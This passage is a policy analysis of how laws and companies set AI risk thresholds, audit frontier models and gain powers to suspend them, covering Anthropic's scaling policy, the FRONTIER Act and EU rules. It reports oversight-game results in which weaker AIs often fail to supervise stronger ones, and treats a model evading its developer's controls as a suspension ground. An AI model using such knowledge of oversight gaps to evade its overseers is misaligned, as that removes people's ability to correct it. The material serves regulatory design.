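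The estimates can also be far above any limit that other industries would accept. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. British regulators treat a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times that limit. Experts thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models would together bring the chance of an epidemic down to 0.4 per cent, but the remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is still ten times the British limit.

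Companies often express judgements about risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 60 per cent would put the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 0.4 per cent. Another who takes them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent would put it at about 2.3 per cent. A law that accepted verbal conclusions would need to define the words.

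Developers also have an obvious reason to choose low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each estimate the likelihood of one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. This would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate, although whoever chose the steps would still have considerable influence over it.

### Proposals for explicit limits

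Some people want to make such a number central to regulation. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI, before they build it. The term refers to Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who reportedly let the first atomic test proceed because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark estimated the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI at about 90 per cent.

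Tegmark and three colleagues studied games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rank players, the overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and 9 to 14 per cent in three others. These results give good reason to worry about weak overseers, but the probability of losing control in the real world also depends on how people use the system and what other safeguards they have. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate energies and reaction rates, but even their surviving report on the danger gives no probability. A legal limit of one in three million would probably stop all development of such systems, since no current method could show that a developer had met it.

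Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. A system strong in all three would also need approval of its safety plan before training, and its safety case would have to guarantee that the risk stays below that level. Systems trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, would be illegal until countries agreed to lift the cap.

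Aguirre's scheme requires the strongest evidence for the most dangerous combination of abilities, which seems right. But it lets the authorities decide how much risk to allow, so it does not solve the problem of choosing a number. It also needs a workable test for when a system is "strong" in each ability. The scheme's compute caps are much easier to enforce, though they would go out of date like other compute thresholds.

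The most ambitious approach is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the chance that it does not. Regulators could compare such a bound directly with a legal limit, without requiring billions of tests.

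A proven bound is only as reliable as the model of the world it rests on. Engineers can describe a power grid well, so a developer might prove useful bounds on a grid controller's behaviour. Nobody has a comparable model of biology or of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice. Supporters reply that the verifier can allow for uncertainty about the world, but if that uncertainty is large, the proven bound may be too weak to meet any reasonable limit.

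### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, shows how commercial pressure affects thresholds. The first version, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to specified capability levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this version as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

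Anthropic found the levels harder to recognise than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had become available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

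The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer lists specific controls for future levels of capability. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is under control, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can already make such arguments and it cannot. With many developers now competing, both conditions might fail to hold.

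Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, and add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. The revision also removed a threshold that would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher. The first threshold for AI research is now a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

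Critics and defenders agree on many of the facts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, although he thanks the company for admitting it in advance. In a second post, he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument, so the arrangement depends on trust. Williams and Freund, who are more favourable, note that the old policy already had an escape clause, that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that it now publishes regular assessments of overall risk.

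The thresholds have continued to change. By 8 July, Anthropic had issued four further versions of its policy, and its August risk report lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo, compares two versions of the company's stock-market filing. In the version of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching its threshold for faster AI research. In the version of 10 November, it said the threshold should be treated as reached. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic had changed its judgement but had not necessarily observed anything new.

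Around the same time, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. This estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold measures a doubling against the pace of 2018 to 2024, not the pace a year earlier.

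Anthropic will extend the six-week training delay that it announced on 30 November if safety progress is too slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained ones for research. Amodei also called for the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic dropped its own conditional commitment to pause nine months earlier, and now wants the government to impose something similar on everyone. This is consistent with its argument about competition, which is a good argument for a statute. But a legal threshold would have the same zone of ambiguity, and a developer facing a compulsory pause would have even more reason to deny that it had reached the threshold.

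### Ranges, indicators, reviews and defaults

A statute could reduce these problems by requiring developers to report a range of risk and applying the limit to the upper end. In the cyberattack example, the limit would apply to the $6.1 billion figure rather than the $1.2 billion median. Developers could then benefit from research that narrows the range. Overconfidence could narrow it too, so a regulator should also ask assessors to forecast smaller, measurable events. If the actual results fall outside an assessor's 90 per cent ranges much more often than one time in ten, the regulator should widen that assessor's other ranges.

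Two limits, as used by British nuclear regulators, would handle ambiguity better than one. An operator cannot proceed if its risk is above the upper limit, and needs no further measures if its risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, it must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard requires continued effort from an operator whose risk is uncertain, though critics call it vague. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a developer to notify its board or regulator, or to run deeper tests, even when the risk estimate is too unreliable to justify a ban.

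A decision based on several indicators depends less on any one flawed benchmark, but it also depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose a law uses three indicators, such as a capability test, a laboratory study and a record of incidents. Assume that each misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Models count as dangerous if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
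|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator flags them | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two flag them | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three flag them | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three indicators to agree would miss nearly half of the dangerous models. Acting on any one of them is better if the consequence is modest, such as more testing, while a long ban might reasonably require two. Real indicators often miss the same dangerous models, so acting on any one would provide less protection than the table suggests.

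Regular reviews would keep thresholds up to date as tests and threats change. Anthropic's four revisions between April and July show that a company can learn quickly, but also that it can easily alter a limit its next model is about to reach. A statute could require the regulator to publish its reasons for each change and to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins afterwards. Stricter thresholds could take effect sooner, since models already in use may pose a newly discovered danger.

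Outcomes will probably depend more often on the default rule for inconclusive evidence than on the number chosen as the threshold, because the most capable models are the most likely to produce ambiguous evidence. In biology, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof, as OpenAI did with Astra. If a law set a deadline for better evidence and the developer still could not show that the model was below the threshold, the safeguards would remain and the developer could not move the model to a riskier use. This would place the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer is best placed to reduce that uncertainty.

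## Who checks the evidence, and what follows if it falls short

A law can make developers bear the burden of uncertainty only if someone else decides whether their evidence is good enough. The laws and bills use four kinds of checker: the developer itself, an auditor it hires, a verifier the government licenses, and a government tester. The table's entries for the auditor and the verifier follow the FRONTIER Act, which has rules for both.

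| Checker | Access | Independence | Capacity | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | None | Large | Can stop its own model |
| Paid auditor | Records, staff and systems needed to judge compliance | Developer chooses and pays | Few qualified firms | Reports |
| Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer chooses, but government can revoke the licence | None licensed yet | Recommends changes and refers imminent dangers |
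| Government tester | Whatever the law or an agreement provides, plus classified intelligence | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to politics | Small staff on public pay | Depends on the statute |

The voluntary arrangements of autumn 2026 mainly improve access for outsiders. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But if one of OpenAI's four evaluators concluded that a training run was dangerous, the company could lawfully continue the run or end the agreement. The companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but they too could lawfully ignore the auditor's findings.

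### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, both give the auditor the narrow job of checking whether a developer followed its own plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, although the developer could require it to work on the premises and restrict its note-taking. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the plan and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

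The bill is unclear about how much of that report officials would see. One clause requires the developer to send the government the redacted version, while another requires it to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The industry wants more secrecy. When the sponsors published their discussion draft in June, a policy director at the trade group NetChoice complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could put trade secrets at risk, according to ArcaMax.

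Two California bills from 2025 approached auditing differently. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and to encourage it, developers of certified models would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A lenient certifier would therefore have weakened victims' claims as well as the inspection. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency and that members of the public be able to report their misconduct. Enrolment lets a state find and exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't show that the rest know how to examine a frontier model.

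*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation so that government bodies can check companies' claims.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

An organisation applying for a verifier's licence would have to propose its own metrics and methods, list its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications, and explain how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

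Letting applicants propose the method is useful because tests of frontier models change quickly and verifiers with different methods may find different faults. But the verifiers' results would be hard to compare, and an agency without the expertise to design a test may also lack the expertise to reject a bad one.

A verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings with that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

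With six months between reports, a developer could release a model the day after one report and replace it before the next. The bill deals with this partly through extra reports. The verifier would have seven days to file a supplementary report if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

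The scheme is weakest after the verifier has given its opinion. A developer that failed to hire a verifier, denied it access or missed a report would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to meet the standard. The developer must describe the corrections it "has taken or intends to take", and a developer that wrote "none" would arguably have complied. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the bill doesn't specify who would have to act, what they would have to correct, or what would happen if they refused.

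The verifier can trigger stronger action only if it finds that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the bill's broad reporting duties, which would require a developer to report a loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was harmed. The post concludes that under the bill the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events".

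The bill could also leave a period with very little checking. Its ban on overlapping state laws has no delayed start, but developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks and undergo their first audits. Verification would begin later, a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to do the work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence another three months, verification would begin about 21 months after enactment. The ban covers "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue that it could keep enforcing an existing law. However, the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the three existing state laws as examples of what the ban is meant to cover. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the ban until the federal audits and verifiers were working.

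### Who pays the checkers, and who is qualified

A verifier that depends on its client's money has a reason to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban and leaves verifiers' fees to regulations on conflicts of interest. The United States has roughly five frontier developers. A verifier whose only clients were two of them, each paying $20 million a year, would lose half its income if its findings led one to switch.

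Good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Repeat checks might work less well for AI, because the risk from a model is harder to measure again than smoke. But a regulator could still assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

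The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers one strong reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This exception protects verifiers that give unwelcome advice, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, in which developers and officials would struggle to find the important ones.

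Victims of a disaster would have little recourse against a careless verifier. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, a negligent verifier would have little to lose besides its licence, and the agency that granted the licence would also decide whether to revoke it.

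The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a critique, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. Khan argues that there is no meaningful pool of outside auditors qualified for frontier AI today. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Khan suggests that, with about five developers to examine, government staff could start sooner than outside auditors and would be easier to keep independent. She accepts that the work could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which might justify using both.

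Government testers would still need to recruit from the companies they examine. According to Khan, the June draft implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Khan says the main constraints at that level of funding would be the salaries of scarce experts and the cost of classified computing facilities. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with industry. Khan recommends rules on recusal and a waiting period before staff move between the agency and the industry.

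The contributors to *Trust but Verify* illustrate how small this field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves is improper, but a waiting period of two or three years could exclude a noticeable share of the people able to do the job. A regulator might do better with shorter waiting periods and a strict rule against assessing a recent employer.

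The shortage and the conflicts of interest also affect how the tests are written. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the leading companies, using measurements the companies supply. Khan warns that a neutral statute based on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". She would let companies contribute, but the public body would publish the methods, have independent experts validate them, and decide their final content.

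### Government tests before release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo a compulsory CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

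Khan considers disclosure and liability workable for most risks, but not for catastrophes. She is more critical of the deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams, an evaluation takes one team a month, and the statutory deadline is one month. The teams could evaluate 24 models a year, more than the 20 that five developers would produce if each released four. But if four developers submitted models in the same week, two would reach the public untested. Such clusters are likely because developers tend to respond quickly to each other's releases. A company that expected an unfavourable result could also time its submission for when the queue was longest.

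If the developer had to wait instead, an underfunded agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely, and a hostile administration could understaff the agency to cause such delays. Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload, or allowing a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. In the example, a single one-month extension would give the two teams time to finish all four models, and no developer would wait more than two months.

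OpenAI argues against giving CAISI a veto because a strong system needs several sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that preventing one government censor from blocking a company's product is a legitimate aim. But that aim better supports a right of appeal than having no power to stop a release. In its 30 November paper, OpenAI moved closer to accepting a duty to demonstrate safety.

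The federal government's current scheme is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that the June executive order lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the detailed framework, but didn't disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft and submitted edits. Five Democratic senators objected to the administration's "opaque standards" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Some of the tests have to stay secret, but a company needs to know what counts as a bad result.

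Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act*, introduced in July, would require developers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Developers that failed to do so would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The text from Warner's office (2026) defines frontier models by their performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, including performance they could reach after modification. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests for applying that definition.

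Three weeks is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra, though far too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novices. But the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that the bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests. Like OpenAI's proposal, the bill would inform the government without giving it a decision to make.

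Warner also has a later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to keep pressing for it. Cruz's objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

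### Whether the tested model is the released one

A test before release protects the public only if the model released is the one that was tested. The simplest way to check this is with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's hundreds of billions of weights would produce a completely different code. The tester would record the hash of the model it examined, and an inspector could later check that the model on the machines that serve customers has the same hash.

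Developers often have innocent reasons to change the file, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. Rounding changes every hash and sometimes the model's behaviour, so the tester should examine the version that customers will use. A model with the same weights can also behave very differently with other instructions, filters or tools, so the record has to cover the whole configuration. Warner's July bill would require developers to hand over the weights, configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to operate the model. An agency with all of these could come close to rebuilding the commercial system.

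Someone still has to check what is running on the company's machines. Inspectors could inspect a random sample of them. Some chips can also produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, but extending this to every machine in a large data centre would take work.

An examiner without access to the machines can send the same prompts to the tested copy and to the public service, then compare the answers. If a substitute model would give recognisably different answers to 5 per cent of prompts, 100 prompts would have a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of revealing the difference. This would catch a developer that switched to a cheaper model without disclosing it. However, the change that matters could affect only one prompt in a million, and this test would very probably miss it.

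Access to the weights also makes the tests stronger. Examiners can fine-tune the model, inspect its internals, and ask it as many questions as they like without the developer watching. They can also test a stored copy after an incident to find out whether the fault was there all along.

The drawback is the risk of theft, because an agency that held several companies' weights would be an exceptionally attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Examiners could avoid this risk by working on the developer's machines, but they would then have to rely on the developer to give them the right model. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to "systems" and to all other information reasonably necessary, but its access clause does not mention weights. A developer might argue that a verifier can judge a safety framework without the weights. The verifier would have to report any material limit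 on its access, but could not overrule the developer.

### Powers to stop a model

When a checker finds that the evidence falls short, the four main regimes give the decision to different people and require different findings.

| Regime | Who decides | Finding needed | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
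| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from listed causes | Suspend the model |
| Sanders-Casar (bill) | New federal department | None, because the developer needs approval | Refuse approval; criminal penalties for going ahead without it |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Breach of a duty, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fines |

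Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold one and decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

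A final order would last 90 days, so the two together could stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that violated the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

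The Secretary's burden of proof is fairly light. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but may choose the officer who presides. A court could not normally review the provisional order until a final one replaced it. It could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, not merely because the judge would have decided the case differently.

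Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill in October 2026. According to Politico's reporting, as given in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. It could do so only over a danger that came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and that met the FRONTIER Act's minimum for casualties or damage. Independent evaluators would register with the department and could take fees from the companies they evaluate, as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

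Both texts would bar other federal officials from suspending models on the grounds they cover. Anthropic has a direct interest in this because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A power to stop a company's main product on short notice could be used to punish a political opponent, and a judge is a better safeguard against that than a hearing officer. But the model could stay in use until the judge ruled. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear, but evidence about a frontier model is seldom clear.

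Anthropic's draft also looks narrower than the policy framework the company published in June. Khan describes that framework as a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, and a model can fail a safety test long before it poses an imminent danger. A company spokesperson, however, told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

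The EU's powers are broader and do not depend on a risk being imminent. When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the source code. It can begin with a structured dialogue and make the developer's promises binding. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. These powers are only a few months old, so nobody knows how readily the Commission will use them against a large American company.

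The fines differ greatly in size. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day would be less than 1 per cent of that, and the $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order about 9 per cent. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, more than three years of the ordinary American penalty. A profitable developer could treat the ordinary penalty as a business expense, so the court injunctions the bill also allows would probably matter more.

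### A doubtful model under the four regimes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days but cannot rule out that the model would substantially help a novice make a dangerous virus. The results of its written tests are ambiguous, and a laboratory trial would take months. Nobody knows of any group planning an attack, so no harm is imminent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could report a serious deficiency and recommend that the developer wait for the trial. The developer would have 14 days to reply, by which time the model would already be on the market. The verifier could refer the case for an emergency order only if it found the risk imminent. But large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce them. If the developer had committed in its framework to stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out this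 ability, a court could order it to apply them. Without such a commitment, the release would go ahead, although the public would see a redacted version of the verifier's warning within about a month.

Anthropic's draft would probably lead to the same result more directly. Without an imminent risk, the evaluator would have nothing to report within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would have no case to bring before the judge.

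Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the model would stay off the market, because the developer would need approval and the new department could refuse it if the evidence was inconclusive. If the department decided that the model could help people design biological weapons, the bill's permanent ban might apply, however good the model's safeguards were. Anyone who released the model anyway would risk prison. The public would be safe from the model, but if the trial later showed that it was harmless, they would still go without it until the department acted on the new evidence.

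In the EU, the developer could release the model without waiting for the Commission if it judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria. The Commission could then evaluate the model and order safeguards or a withdrawal if the ambiguous results amounted to a "substantiated" concern. Such an order would work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for one with published weights.

Two of the four regimes would therefore probably allow the model's release, one would allow it but might later have the model withdrawn, and one would block it. Doubtful cases like this are likely to be common. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models in which they could not rule out dangerous abilities, and in each case the company decided for itself what to do.

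Congress could deal with such cases without adopting the whole Sanders-Casar approach. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Secretary restrict a model in part, such as by limiting it to particular users or purposes or restricting it until it has specified safeguards, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could add a lower trigger that applies when a verifier or government tester finds that the developer has not ruled out a specified dangerous ability. The Secretary could then limit access to vetted users and require the stricter safeguards for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while the developer completes better tests. A full suspension would still require proof of an imminent danger. The verifier's most likely finding would then have some legal effect, and the developer would lose only part of its market during the tests.
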